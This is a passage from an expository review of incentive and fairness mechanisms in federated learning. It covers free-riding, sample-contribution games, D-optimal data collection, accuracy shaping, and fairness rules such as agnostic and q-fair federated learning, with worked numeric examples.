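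Splitting each coalition's surplus equally has no such guarantee. In three of five test cases built from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, equal splitting left no Nash-stable arrangement. The pairwise payments led to a stable arrangement with the highest estimated total benefit in all five. The organiser has to know or estimate each coalition's worth, and the payments must not exceed it.

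*Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers participants who decide without seeing one another's private information and who can buy the finished model instead of helping to train it. The buyers' payments fund rewards for those who train. Buying suits institutions with little data or high costs, but the option also gives everyone another reason not to contribute data, so the price and the rewards have to be set together.

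Li and colleagues also find that adding participants can help at first and then do harm. With noise of 10 and heterogeneity of 1, their formula gives an error of 2 for a participant with 5 samples training alone. As partners with 25 samples each join, the shared model's error falls to about 0.94 with four or five partners, then rises slowly towards 1.

### Joining and leaving over many rounds

Real collaborations run for years, and participants can change their minds. In *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, Yi, Niu and Wei (2025) first model a single decision about whether to join, then repeat it. Every participant has n records, and the participants' true means are evenly spaced along a line, Δ apart. The model uses a proxy for each participant's error, derived from performance bounds. For a participant who stays out, the proxy is a/n, where a is a constant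 for the learning problem. For one who joins, it is a/(kn), where k is the number who join, plus the distance between the participant's own mean and the average mean of those who join.

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own decision. This game has two kinds. In one, nobody joins, because the first to join would be training alone. In the other, a run of neighbours on the line joins and everyone else stays out. The run has about 2a/(nΔ) members, so fewer join when participants differ more or when each has more data of its own.

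With the paper's figures of 20 participants, n = 100 and a = 790, and with means one unit apart, 15 participants join. A participant who stays out has a loss of 7.9. Joining reduces this to about 0.5 for the participant in the middle of the group, but only to 7.5 for those at the edges. Any 15 neighbours can form the group, so there are six such equilibria, and whether a participant near either end of the line joins depends on which one arises.

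If the size of the group is unique and odd, these equilibria also have the lowest possible total cost. Yi and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the even spacing. Donahue and Kleinberg's example with 1, 8 and 15 samples shows that equilibria and lowest-cost arrangements can differ in a related game.

When the decision repeats and participants know everything about one another, including their means, they can sustain one of these groups by threatening to stop collaborating for good if anyone deviates. They also have to agree on which of the six groups to form.

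Yi and colleagues propose a rule that needs less information. After each round, the organiser announces how many took part and the average of their means. Each potential participant then works out whether it would have done better had it alone made the opposite choice, and switches if so. If nobody takes part at the start, nobody ever joins. Otherwise, the group ends up within one participant of an equilibrium.

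Because everyone switches at once, the group may never settle. Suppose 16 neighbours have joined in the example. The two at the edges each incur a loss of 7.99, so both leave. With 14 members remaining, each of the two that left would gain by returning, so both rejoin, and the cycle repeats forever.

The rule assumes that a participant knows its own true mean exactly. Donahue and Kleinberg assume much less, and a hospital with few patients can't know its mean that precisely. The announcements can also reveal more than intended, because if exactly one participant joins between two rounds and nobody leaves, anyone can calculate its mean from the two averages and the two counts.

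### Contributing less when everyone wants the same model

So far, participants have had a fixed amount of data and disagreed because their right answers differ. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) instead assume that one rule is correct for everybody, but that participants see different cases and have to pay for each labelled example they contribute.

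Participant i chooses how many examples, m_i, to draw at random from its own cases, at a cost of c_i each. The organiser pools all the examples and picks a rule that fits them. The participant wants an error of at most ε on its own cases with probability at least 1 − δ. Its utility is 1 − c_i·m_i if it reaches this target and −c_i·m_i if it misses. The paper shows that, under standard conditions, a participant who trades accuracy smoothly against cost stops at the same point as one with a suitably chosen target.

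The model also assumes that every participant could reach its target alone, so it doesn't cover the rare diseases for which joint training is most useful.

Procaccia and colleagues used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, to check that it matters who supplies the examples. They trained a classifier on totals of 10 to 450 examples from the two writers with the most examples, varying the first writer's share of each total and repeating each setting 100 times. The first writer's loss fell steadily as that writer's share rose. For a fixed share, more examples lowered the loss for both writers.

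The theory also assumes that extra data from one participant never harm another. The experiment does not quite test this, because adding only the second writer's examples both raises the total and lowers the first writer's share. Handwriting may also differ between writers in ways that change the right answer, which the theory rules out.

#### Alice and Bob

Suppose there are two types of patient, A and B, and one labelled example of a type is enough to get that type right. A share 1 − 2ε of Alice's patients are type A and 2ε are type B. Bob's proportions are reversed. Getting the rarer type wrong would give either of them an error of 2ε, which is over the limit, so both need at least one example of each type.

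Let ε be 0.01 and δ be 0.05. If Alice and Bob each contribute one example, there is a 96 percent chance that the two examples cover both types. Both meet their targets with two examples in total.

If Bob contributes nothing, Alice has to keep drawing until she gets a type B patient, and only 2 percent of her patients are type B. She needs 149 examples to be 95 percent sure of getting one. That number grows in proportion to 1/ε, so with ε = 0.001 she needs about 1,500.

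Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. When each contributes one example, neither can drop out without missing the target. When Alice contributes 149, Bob meets his target without contributing, and Alice would miss hers with one fewer. The equilibrium analysis assumes that everyone's costs and mix of patients are known, so the waste does not come from ignorance. Alice and Bob could agree to contribute one example each, and neither would have a reason to break the agreement.

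#### When no agreement holds

Sometimes no such agreement exists. Procaccia and colleagues describe a case with three participants. One example from participant 1 satisfies participants 1 and 3, one from participant 2 satisfies participants 1 and 2, and one from participant 3 satisfies participants 2 and 3.

If only participant 1 contributes, participant 2 is not satisfied and adds an example. That example also satisfies participant 1, who stops. Now participant 3 is not satisfied and adds an example, which lets participant 2 stop, and so on round the circle. If all three contribute, any one of them can stop. The game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each participant's contribution is fixed. An equilibrium always exists if participants choose at random how much to contribute, but hospitals do not normally decide how many patients to enrol that way.

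*One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) had already distinguished stable equilibria in games of this kind, where no participant wants to reduce its own contribution, from envy-free ones, where no participant would rather have another's share of the work.

Even the best equilibrium can require more data than full cooperation. Suppose Alice has many types of patient, at most one of which reacts badly to a drug. Bob has a rare type that reacts badly exactly when one of Alice's types does. Bob's rare patients are so few that he meets his target without any data, so he contributes nothing in any equilibrium, and Alice must check all her types. If Bob supplied enough examples to include his rare type, Alice could stop checking when those patients reacted well. Otherwise, she would only have to find the one type that reacts badly.

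In this construction, the best equilibrium needs (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/log(1/δ) times as much data as cooperation. The ratio has no upper limit as ε shrinks, but it grows slowly. With δ = 0.05, it is about 2.5 for ε = 0.01 and 4.1 for ε = 0.0001.

### Assigning contributions and paying for them

An organiser could avoid these problems by telling each participant how many examples to supply. But even if the organiser knows everyone's costs and distribution of cases, and participants have to comply, finding the cheapest allocation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Checking whether a given number of examples is enough is already NP-hard with a single participant, because the examples have to rule out every rule that would do too badly, and choosing a few examples that together do this is a well-known hard problem called set cover.

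Procaccia and colleagues get round this with an approximation. For two candidate rules that differ too much for some participant to tolerate a mix-up, let p_i be the probability that a case from participant i falls where the rules disagree. The chance that no example distinguishes them is the product of the terms (1 − p_i)^m_i, which must be small. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that is linear in the m_i. Minimising the total cost under one such condition per pair of rules is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

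For a finite set H of candidate rules, the program assigns at most (log(1/δ) + log|H|)/log(1/δ) times the minimum total number of examples. For Alice and Bob, it assigns slightly more than one example each, which rounds up to two each, or four in total instead of two. In a test on FEMNIST with 5 to 50 candidate rules, it assigned 1.7 to 4.2 times as many examples as the smallest allocation found by search.

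The organiser usually has to ask participants about their cases, and they could lie to get a smaller share of the work. To prevent this, the paper's payment scheme reimburses each participant for the exact cost of its examples and adds a constant C_i that does not depend on its own report. The participant's utility is then 1 + C_i if it meets its target and C_i if it doesn't, however many examples it supplies. An honest report guarantees that it meets the target, so it cannot gain by lying.

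This works only if the organiser knows the cost per example, for instance from a fixed labelling contract, and checks that participants supply what it assigned them. The incentive to be honest is also weak, since a participant loses nothing by lying if it still meets its target.

Someone also has to fund the payments. The constants can be negative, which makes them entry fees. A participant that would otherwise work alone will accept a fee worth up to the number of examples it would need to reach its target alone, which is 149 for Alice. In her case, a fee worth two examples from each participant would cover the whole project. But the organiser has to set each fee without relying on that participant's own report, so it cannot be sure of breaking even.

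Procaccia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, paying the cost plus a constant is the only rule under which nobody can gain by lying. The proof covers two participants, an approximate method with some slack in its allocations, and payments that depend on a participant's own report only through the number of examples assigned to it. A classic alternative, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, pays each participant according to its effect on everyone else, but it requires solving for the exact optimum, which the organiser was trying to avoid because it is hard.

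### Misreporting

Participants can also distort the updates they send during training. Augello, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Selfish Clients in Federated Learning*, study participants who want the shared model to fit their own data better. These participants know how many others there are and see how the shared model changes each round. They use this to estimate the others' average update, then exaggerate their own to move the shared model toward one that fits their data.

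An experiment tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, each holding data from only two of the ten categories. A single selfish participant became more accurate on its own data the more it exaggerated, while the others lost accuracy. With two selfish participants, exaggeration helped them only up to a point, beyond which it disrupted training. With three or more, training failed altogether unless the organiser had a defence.

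For example, two participants might each report a number to an organiser, who averages the two numbers. The first wants the average to be 0 and the second wants it to be 10. If the second reports 10, the first should report −10. The second should then report 30, the first −30, and so on, so the reports never settle.

Augello and colleagues do not want to exclude selfish participants, because the model would then perform badly for people in their sub-populations. Their organiser treats unusually large updates as suspect and moves them towards the median update. An honest hospital with unusual patients may also send large updates, so this defence could reduce its legitimate influence.

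Competitors may even try to make one another's models worse. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) considers participants who all want to estimate the same overall mean but also gain when the others' estimates are poor. Each can add noise to its report and subtract that noise from the result it gets back. There is no equilibrium with finite distortion, because a participant gains by adding more noise as long as the others use its report at all.

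Dorner and colleagues propose a fine proportional to the squared distance between a participant's report and the average report, with the proceeds shared among the other participants. The organiser needs only the reports to calculate it. If the fine is high enough, honesty is an equilibrium, and the expected net payment is zero when averaged over the possible true means. But a participant whose true mean is far from the others' would pay more than it receives, even if it reports honestly.

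A version without money sends noisier results to participants whose reports look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues later found a gap in its proof while using a language model to translate their results into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A participant who ignores the organiser's results loses nothing when those results become noisier, so it can add as much noise as it likes. The corrected theorem therefore limits how far participants may rely on their own data alone.

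## Theory of which data self-interested participants contribute

Alice and Bob decided how many examples to contribute, but each drew them at random from their own cases. A cancer registry can also choose which kinds of patients to follow up. It can include more young patients, or more patients with a rare tumour site, and such choices determine whom the combined data represent. Huang and colleagues model these choices as a game. The organiser wants data that cover the whole population, while each participant values precision only on its own sub-population and pays for every record it collects.

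### Precision, directions and cost

The model assumes that the same linear relation, y = θᵀx + e, holds for everybody, where y is a patient's outcome, x is a list of the patient's features, θ contains the unknown effects of those features, and e is random noise with variance 1. Since θ is the same for everybody, other participants' data never bias the estimate of it. Participants can disagree only about which records to collect and who should pay for them.

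A record is informative only in the direction in which its features point. A patient with x = (1, 0) helps to estimate the first effect and reveals nothing about the second. A patient with x = (1, 1) reveals something about their sum. The information matrix adds this up over all records:

M(w) = w₁·x₁x₁ᵀ + … + w_n·x_nx_nᵀ,

where w_i is the number of records with features x_i. The prediction for a patient with features x then has variance xᵀM(w)⁻¹x. With 100 records at (1, 0) and 25 at (0, 1), the variance is 0.01 for the first kind of patient, 0.04 for the second kind and 0.05 for a patient with x = (1, 1). Choosing the w's to make such variances small is the subject of experiment design, a branch of statistics that normally assumes a single experimenter.

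In this model a sub-population is a set of feature lists, and what counts is the directions they span. Participant k can sample only from its own set, which spans r_k independent directions. Its local information matrix M_k(w) measures how precisely everybody's records together determine θ in those directions. Its utility is

u_k(w) = f(M_k(w)) − c_k × (number of records k collects),

where c_k is its cost per record, including any privacy risk. The function f, the criterion, turns the matrix into one number. Huang and colleagues compare five standard ones:

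- **D-criterion:** the logarithm of the determinant of M_k.
- **A-criterion:** minus the sum of the variances over the directions.
- **E-criterion:** minus the largest variance in any direction.
- **G-criterion:** minus the largest prediction variance for any case in the set.
- **V-criterion:** minus the average prediction variance over the cases in the set.

With a single direction, the D-criterion is the logarithm of the precision (one divided by the variance). A participant that works alone and collects w records at a cost of c per record has a utility of log w − c·w, which is highest at w = 1/c. If c = 0.01, it collects 100 records and gets a variance of 0.01.

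### When selfish choices give the right mix

Suppose all participants have the same cost per record and everyone receives the shared model. Huang and colleagues prove that under the D-criterion, the participants' equilibrium choices together produce the same mix of records that an organiser would choose to maximise log det M(w) with the same total number of records. For each of the other four criteria, they show that the equilibrium mix can be suboptimal.

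The reason is a property of determinants. For any participant k,

log det M(w) = log det M_k(w) + a term that k's own records cannot change.

The last term concerns the directions outside k's sub-population, where k collects nothing. So k raises the global score by as much as it raises its own. All the participants are in effect maximising the same function, log det M(w) minus total spending, and when costs are equal, only the best mix maximises it.

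A small example with three separate features shows how the other criteria differ. Participant 1 cares about the first feature, participant 2 cares about the other two, and each record costs 0.01. An efficient mix has equal numbers of all three kinds of record.

| Criterion | Records on feature 1 | Records on features 2 and 3, each |
|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 100 |
| A | 10 | 10 |
| E, G or V | 10 | 7.1 |

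The totals differ between rows because the criteria measure precision in different units, so only the proportions matter. Under the E- and G-criteria, participant 2 cares only about its worse direction. It has to contribute two records to improve that direction, one for each feature, so it contributes fewer of each. Under the V-criterion, each record improves only half of participant 2's average.

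The A-criterion gives the right mix of records here, but not when records overlap. In the paper's example, participant 1 can sample (1, 1) and (1, 0), and participant 2 can sample (0, 1). Participant 2 ignores how its records help participant 1 separate the two effects.

These failures vary a lot in size. In the table's last row, the worst variance is about 14 percent higher than the best mix would give with the same number of records. In the A-criterion example, solving the paper's equations puts 16, 43 and 41 percent of the records on the three kinds of patient. The optimum is 15, 42 and 42 percent, and the loss of precision is under a tenth of a percent. The loss can be much larger under the worst-case criteria. With 100 participants who care about one feature each and another who cares about 100 features, the worst variance would be 5.5 times the lowest possible with the same number of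 records.

Under the D-criterion, a participant also can't change anyone's incentives by rescaling its features, such as by recording age in months instead of years. Huang and colleagues recommend the criterion for collaborative studies for both reasons, but they caution that the result depends on costs rising in proportion to the number of records.

The theorem is about the mix of data that participants collect, not the amount. If ten hospitals care about the same single direction and each record costs 0.01, they collect 100 records in total, the same number that one hospital would collect alone. The sum of their utilities would be highest at 1,000 records.

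Second, the mix is representative in the sense of coverage. When the averages for younger and older patients are estimated separately, the D-criterion calls for equal numbers from both groups, whatever their shares of the population. This suits an organiser less well if it wants the data to match the population's proportions or to minimise average squared error. In the earlier example, where 90 percent of patients were younger, minimising that error required 75 percent of the records to come from younger patients.

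### Who contributes nothing

Under the D-criterion, one more record with features x raises a participant's score by about xᵀM⁻¹x, which is the current variance of its prediction for a patient with those features. A participant therefore keeps collecting as long as this variance is above its cost per record. If other participants' data have already brought the variance below that cost, it collects nothing.

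Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four participants. Each of the first three cares about a different feature and pays c per record. The fourth cares about patients with x = (0, 1, 1), so it needs the sum of the second and third effects, and it pays at least 2c per record. With c = 0.01, the first three each collect 100 records and get a variance of 0.01. Their records give the fourth a variance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Another record would be worth at most 0.02 to the fourth and would cost it at least that much, so it contributes nothing. If its cost per record is exactly 0.02, it would have collected 50 records alone and reached the same variance.

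Its cost has to be that high for it to free-ride completely. The formulas give these equilibria for lower costs (the first participant always collects 100):

| Fourth participant's cost per record | Records from participants 2 and 3, each | Records from participant 4 | Participant 4's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 67 | 67 | 0.010 |
| 0.015 | 80 | 27 | 0.015 |
| 0.020 | 100 | 0 | 0.020 |

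A participant without higher costs can also free-ride if its cases lie between those of others. Suppose the fourth participant's patients had x = (0, ½, ½), halfway between the patients of participants 2 and 3. The others' records would give it a variance of 0.005, which is below even a cost of 0.01, so it would contribute nothing. The hospital with the most ordinary patients would then get the most precise predictions from records collected by the hospitals with patients at the extremes.

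Huang and colleagues prove a result of this kind, again with equal costs, for a participant whose cases another participant "covers". Their formal condition is narrow, requiring that the other participant can sample the same directions with a stronger signal, for example by giving the same drug at twice the dose, which makes each record four times as informative. The participant in the halfway example free-rides even though the example doesn't meet that condition.

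They also prove that if two participants have the same sub-population but different costs, the one with the higher cost contributes nothing, however small the difference.

#### Neglected shared features

Participants may also choose the wrong records to collect. In another example in the paper, many participants each have their own feature and a shared one, and they leave sampling the shared one to others. One other participant can sample only the shared feature, and its signal is weak.

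Suppose the last participant pays 0.00005 per record and the others pay 0.01, but each of the last participant's records carries a hundredth as much information as one of theirs. The last participant collects 20,000 records, which carry as much information as 200 of the others' records. The variance on the shared feature is then 0.005, so no other participant samples that feature.

Huang and colleagues describe such allocations as potentially very inefficient. This one uses far more records than necessary, since 200 good records would have provided as much information as the 20,000 weak ones, but it is cheaper, because the weak records cost 1 in total and the good ones would have cost 2. Because participants jointly maximise information minus total spending, unequal costs do not by themselves make them waste money. Such an allocation does harm if the price omits something, such as a privacy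 risk to each of 20,000 people that the last participant does not bear.

### Giving a worse model to those who contribute less

An organiser could reward participants for their records with money or with the model itself. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, use the model as the reward in a setting where all records are interchangeable. Each participant's utility is the accuracy of the model it receives minus its cost of collecting data. If every participant simply receives the model trained on all the records, only the participant with the lowest cost collects any data, and it collects no more than it would have alone. If the problem is too expensive for any participant to tackle alone, nobody collects any data.

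Their remedy, accuracy shaping, links the accuracy participant i receives to m_i, the number of records it contributes. Let a(m) be the accuracy of a model trained on m records, and let m_i* be the number of records i would collect alone.

1. Up to m_i*, the participant receives a(m_i), the accuracy of a model trained on its own data only.
2. Above m_i*, it receives a(m_i*) + (c_i + ε)(m_i − m_i*). Each extra record earns slightly more accuracy than it costs.
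3. This continues until the promised accuracy reaches what the combined data can deliver. From there on, the participant receives the full shared model.

One of the paper's simplified accuracy curves is a(m) = 0.95 − 2/√m, where m is the number of records. Suppose ten participants have nearly the same cost of collecting data, and each would be willing to collect up to 10,000 records for one more percentage point of accuracy. A participant working alone would collect 10,000 records and reach 93 percent accuracy, and plain sharing leaves all ten at 93 percent. With accuracy shaping, each collects about 26,000 records, and the shared model reaches 94.6 percent.

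The participants do not gain from this, because their extra collection costs cancel the benefit of the extra accuracy. Each has a utility of 0.92, the same as it would have alone. Nine of them were better off under plain sharing, when they got 93 percent accuracy at no cost. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the surplus goes into the model, and so to the people who eventually use it.

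#### The version for different kinds of data

Huang and colleagues extend the idea to participants with different sub-populations. The organiser first computes a target for every kind of record. The target is the set of contributions that maximises log det M(w) while leaving every participant at least as well off as its outside option. It announces the target and then gives participant k a model with only a fraction γ_k of the available information, where

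γ_k = exp(−(c_k/r_k) · S_k).

S_k is the participant's shortfall, which is the number of records it is missing from its target for each kind of record it can collect, summed over those kinds. Extra records of one kind do not offset missing records of another, so the rule enforces the mix as well as the amount.

Multiplying the information matrix by γ_k lowers the participant's D-criterion score by exactly c_k·S_k, the money it saved by under-contributing. The participant also loses the information in the missing records, so under-contributing leaves it worse off. The paper proves that the only equilibrium is for everyone to meet the target. γ_k then equals 1 for every participant, so the organiser doesn't degrade any models.

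If it did have to, it could train on a random fraction γ_k of the records or, as an approximation, provide the model from an earlier training round. In ordinary federated learning, participants see the model after every round and could keep a better one. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using encrypted software or secure hardware to hide the intermediate models.

Solving for the target in the four-participant example, with a cost of 0.02 for the fourth participant, gives:

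| | Plain sharing: records | Variance | Utility | With the rule: records | Variance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 100 | 0.010 | 3.61 | 100 | 0.010 | 3.61 |
| Participants 2 and 3, each | 100 | 0.010 | 3.61 | 203 | 0.0036 | 3.61 |
| Participant 4 | 0 | 0.020 | 3.91 | 126 | 0.0044 | 2.91 |

The free-riding stops and the predictions become much more precise, except for participant 1, whose feature nobody else's records inform.

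### Is that fair?

Huang and colleagues prove that every participant's utility at this equilibrium equals its outside option. They take this as evidence of fairness, writing that "all participating agents benefit equally". This is true, but only because each participant's net benefit is zero. The surplus from collaborating goes into increasing total information instead. In the table, participants 2 and 3 collect twice as much data and are no better off, and participant 4 loses everything it had gained by joining.

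The information participants contribute may improve predictions for patients elsewhere. It also improves predictions for participants' own patients, but the collection costs and privacy risk to their registries offset the full value of that improvement. This offers little to a community that has been exploited in research, which is one of the paper's motivating cases.

The paper also argues that a participant that finds a cheaper way to collect data keeps the benefit, because its outside option improves by the same amount. It adds that when records are interchangeable, a participant with higher utility always contributes at least as much as one with lower utility. But both results follow from differences in cost, and neither gives any participant a share of the gains from collaboration.

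Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite judgment about a similar outcome in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*. In one of their examples, three participants estimate the same mean, at costs of 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per sample. Each wants a low penalty, which is its squared error plus its total collection cost. The participant with the lowest cost per sample has a penalty of 3.63 when it works alone.

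Minimising the total penalty would have the participant with the lowest data-collection cost collect all the samples, raising its penalty from 3.63, its level when working alone, to 4.20. If the organiser also requires individual rationality, so that no participant is worse off than alone, this participant collects about 71 samples and the one with the next-lowest cost collects about 7. The first participant's penalty is then 3.63 again, while the other two participants' penalties fall from 5.14 and 6.32 alone to 1.73 and 1.28. Clinton and colleagues call this potentially unfair, because the participant who collects most of the data gains nothing, and they use bargaining theory to find other divisions.

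Participants gain nothing under Huang and colleagues' scheme because of the target it sets, not because it threatens to degrade the model. For two hospitals with the same single direction and a cost of 0.01, the information-maximising target is 268 records each, which leaves both at their outside option of 3.61. Their total utility would be highest at 100 records each, where both would have 4.30. Using that lower target in the same formula for γ_k makes it an equilibrium too. An organiser could therefore prevent free-riding and still leave the hospitals better off, but with less information.

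A target that leaves participants no gain over working alone can also drive one away if the organiser underestimates its cost. Suppose one of the two hospitals has a true cost of 0.011 and the organiser believes it is 0.01. That hospital would get a utility of 3.34 from meeting the target and 3.51 from working alone, so it would leave.

The threat is also weaker than the utility formula implies, because the formula counts only the model that the organiser returns, and a hospital still has its own records. If one of the two hospitals collects 100 records instead of 268, the organiser returns a model worth about 69 records. The hospital can combine that model with its own 100 records to reach the precision of about 138 records. Its utility is then 3.93, which is higher than if it had met the target. Accuracy shaping does not have this problem at such low contributions, because a participant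 that contributes no more than it would collect alone gets back only what its own data would produce.

### What the model assumes, and later work

Huang and colleagues test their rule only in a toy simulation with two participants and three kinds of record, varying the costs and the angle between the directions. Their rule always produces more data and more information than plain sharing. But the simulation calculates equilibria from the same formulas, so it illustrates the theory without testing whether institutions behave that way. The scale is also unrealistic. For example, at a 45-degree angle and costs of 2 and 3 per record, the two participants together collect three quarters of one record under plain sharing.

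The theory assumes that θ is the same for everyone, that each participant knows the others' sub-populations and costs, and that all records are genuine. Later papers have dropped some of these assumptions, usually by simplifying something else.

Procaccia and colleagues do not need a linear model. Their organiser also does not have to know the sub-populations in advance, because it can use summary figures that participants calculate without sending any records. But each participant samples its own cases at random, so the only choice about the mix of data is how much comes from each participant.

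**Known data quality.** In *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024) consider participants who all want a model for the same target population, but who can each sample only from a distribution that differs from it to some degree. Data quality falls as this difference grows. If the organiser knew each participant's difference, the best plan would be to admit everyone but ask only those with the best data to collect any.

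If a collaboration has to rely on what participants declare about the quality of their data, it unravels, like a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad. Poor data make the shared model worse, so the participants with the best data leave. The average quality then falls, and those with the next best data leave too. In every pure equilibrium, either nobody joins or only the participant with the worst data does. Capitaine and colleagues show that checking the declarations statistically makes full participation one possible equilibrium, with high probability and without payments. Their model gives all participants the same target, so it leaves out the conflict between sub-populations.

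A participant that is required to contribute 200 records could invent them, then subtract their effect from the average it gets back. Clinton and colleagues take into account this and any other manipulation, including combining the returned estimate with one's own data. Their organiser compares each submission with a sample of other participants' data on the same quantity. It then adds noise to the others' remaining data, with more noise for a larger discrepancy, and uses the result to calculate that participant's estimate.

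This works only if enough other participants have collected the same kind of data, so the organiser sometimes has to assign work to participants with higher costs. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium in which nobody is worse off than they would be alone. If sharing each kind of data separately would benefit everyone, the total penalty is at most eight times the lowest that individual rationality allows. Otherwise, it can be larger by a factor of up to √m, where m is the number of participants.

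The guarantee holds only if the other participants are also honest. Clinton and colleagues prove that if a rule makes honesty the best choice whatever others do, each participant's penalty is at least half of what it would be alone, however many take part. Their participants all want to learn every mean, so they share the same goal, as do those of Capitaine and colleagues.

In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026) let participants change how much data they use while a neural network is training. In each round, a participant adjusts its number of examples by a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff, then sends the new number to the organiser with its updated model. The organiser weights the models by these numbers when averaging them, so a participant that contributes less also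 has less influence on the result. In tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the contributions stabilised and the shared model remained competitive.

One of their payoffs comes close to the idea of a sub-population, because the value of another participant's example depends on how much the two participants' mixes of categories overlap. But if the cost is proportional to the number of examples, each participant contributes either the maximum or the minimum whatever the others do, so there is no strategic interaction to model. Maleki and colleagues prove fast convergence to a single equilibrium for payoffs that satisfy a stricter condition. Payoffs with costs that rise ever more steeply could meet it.

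**Fixed sub-populations.** The organiser in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) wants each participant's data to resemble the whole population and pays participants to achieve this. The paper measures skew as half the sum, over all categories, of the absolute difference between the participant's share and the reference share. With ten equally common categories, a participant whose data is split equally between two of them has a skew of 0.8, and one whose data is split equally among all ten has a skew of 0.

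Their bound on training error grows with the square of this skew, which is why they would pay participants to reduce it. A company that labels images might be able to reduce its skew, but a hospital can't choose who falls ill nearby, and collecting data that resemble everyone's patients may do little for its own patients. In Huang and colleagues' model, participants collect data only from their own sub-populations, and the combined data can still cover everyone.

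## What different fairness rules require of a shared model

After participants settle who collects which data, the organiser still has to decide whose errors count most. Huang et al. and Clinton et al. disagreed about whether it is fair for a contributor to gain nothing. Several other rules for dividing the benefits can lead to different models from the same records.

### Two groups and one estimate

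The example below is an illustration calculated for this text, not a result from a study. A large group has 90 samples and a small group has 10. Each wants to know the average outcome among its own people. Single outcomes have a variance of 3, and the two true averages are 0.2 apart. The organiser publishes one estimate, which puts weight w on the small group's sample mean and 1 − w on the large group's. The expected squared errors are:

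- large group: (1 − w)²·3/90 + w²·3/10 + (0.2·w)²
- small group: (1 − w)²·3/90 + w²·3/10 + (0.2·(1 − w))²

The last term is the bias, and the rest is noise, which is the same for both groups.

| Rule | w | Large group's error | Small group's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | – | 0.0333 | 0.3000 |
| Best average, weighted by samples | 0.100 | 0.0304 | 0.0624 |
| Best average, equal weight per group | 0.143 | 0.0314 | 0.0600 |
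| Adjustable compromise (q = 5) | 0.164 | 0.0324 | 0.0593 |
| Best for the worst served, if nobody may do worse than alone | 0.179 | 0.0333 | 0.0590 |
| Best for the worst served | 0.196 | 0.0346 | 0.0589 |
| Equal error | 0.500 | 0.0933 | 0.0933 |

Sharing a model cuts the small group's error from 0.30 to about 0.06 under every rule except equal error, and the choice among those rules changes that error by less than 0.004. But that choice determines whether joining is worthwhile for the large group.

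If the true averages were 1 apart, w = 0.1 would give errors of 0.04 and 0.84, and both groups would do better alone. When two groups weight the shared estimate by sample size, either both gain or both lose. In this example, both gain if the averages are less than about 0.58 apart.

### The best average and the worst-served participant

The best-average rule minimises the global objective p₁F₁ + … + p_KF_K, where F_k is participant k's loss and p_k is its weight. The case for this rule is strongest when the weights are proportional to the number of people each participant serves, because a patient who did not know which group they would belong to would then expect the smallest loss from the resulting model.

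However, the weights usually reflect who supplied the records, and other people may use the model. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) describes a case in which most of the training data come from expensive phones. Of the people who own these phones, 70 percent are technical users, compared with 5 percent of those who own other phones. A model with the best average performance on the training data would suit technical users, even if most of the people who used it were not technical.

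Their alternative is to prepare for any mix of participants:

minimise over models the maximum over λ of λ₁F₁ + … + λ_KF_K,

where the λ's are non-negative weights that add up to one. The maximum puts all the weight on whichever participant has the largest loss, so the rule minimises the loss of the worst served. Mohri and colleagues call this "good-intent fairness", because it stops training from fitting some groups at the expense of others. It cannot correct data that are themselves biased, such as records of salaries from employers who underpay women.

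One of their proofs also shows that the worst-case rule can raise one population's loss by more than it lowers the other's. All of the first population's cases belong to class 1, the second's split evenly between classes 0 and 1, and the model cannot tell the populations apart. With equal weights, the model that minimizes average loss gives class 1 a probability of ¾, and the losses are 0.29 for the first population and 0.84 for the second. Under the worst-case rule, the model gives class 1 a probability of ½, and both losses are 0.69. This lowers the second population's loss by 0.14 but raises the first's by 0.41.

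Small participants also make the rule noisy, for the same reason that equal weights did in the bound by Chen and colleagues. Suppose each group's squared weight is divided by its sample count and the results are added. For the groups of 90 and 10, this sum is ten times as large when all the weight is on the small group as when the weights are proportional to sample counts. With many tiny participants the guarantee is very weak, so Mohri and colleagues recommend grouping similar participants first or limiting the range of λ.

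In the two-group example, the worst-case rule sets w slightly past the point where the large group would rather work alone. This lowers the small group's error by only 0.0001, and if the large group then leaves, the small group's error returns to 0.30.

### An adjustable compromise

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, adapt a formula from wireless networks, where many users share limited capacity. Their organiser minimises

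p₁F₁^(q+1)/(q + 1) + … + p_KF_K^(q+1)/(q + 1).

At q = 0 this rule gives the best average, and as q grows it approaches the worst-case rule. During training, participant k's influence is proportional to p_k·F_k^q. If two participants have equal p's and one has twice the other's loss, that participant has twice the influence at q = 1 and 32 times the influence at q = 5. The rule is attractive mainly because an organiser can improve the model for the worst-served participants without letting any one of them determine the whole model.

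Li and colleagues tested this on four datasets and cut the variance of accuracy across devices by 45 percent on average, while average accuracy stayed about the same. The best result was on vehicle sensor data, where average accuracy rose from 43.0 to 69.9 percent for the worst-served tenth of devices and fell only from 95.7 to 94.0 percent for the best-served tenth. On text from Shakespeare, the worst-served tenth gained 2.4 percentage points and the best-served tenth lost 3.9.

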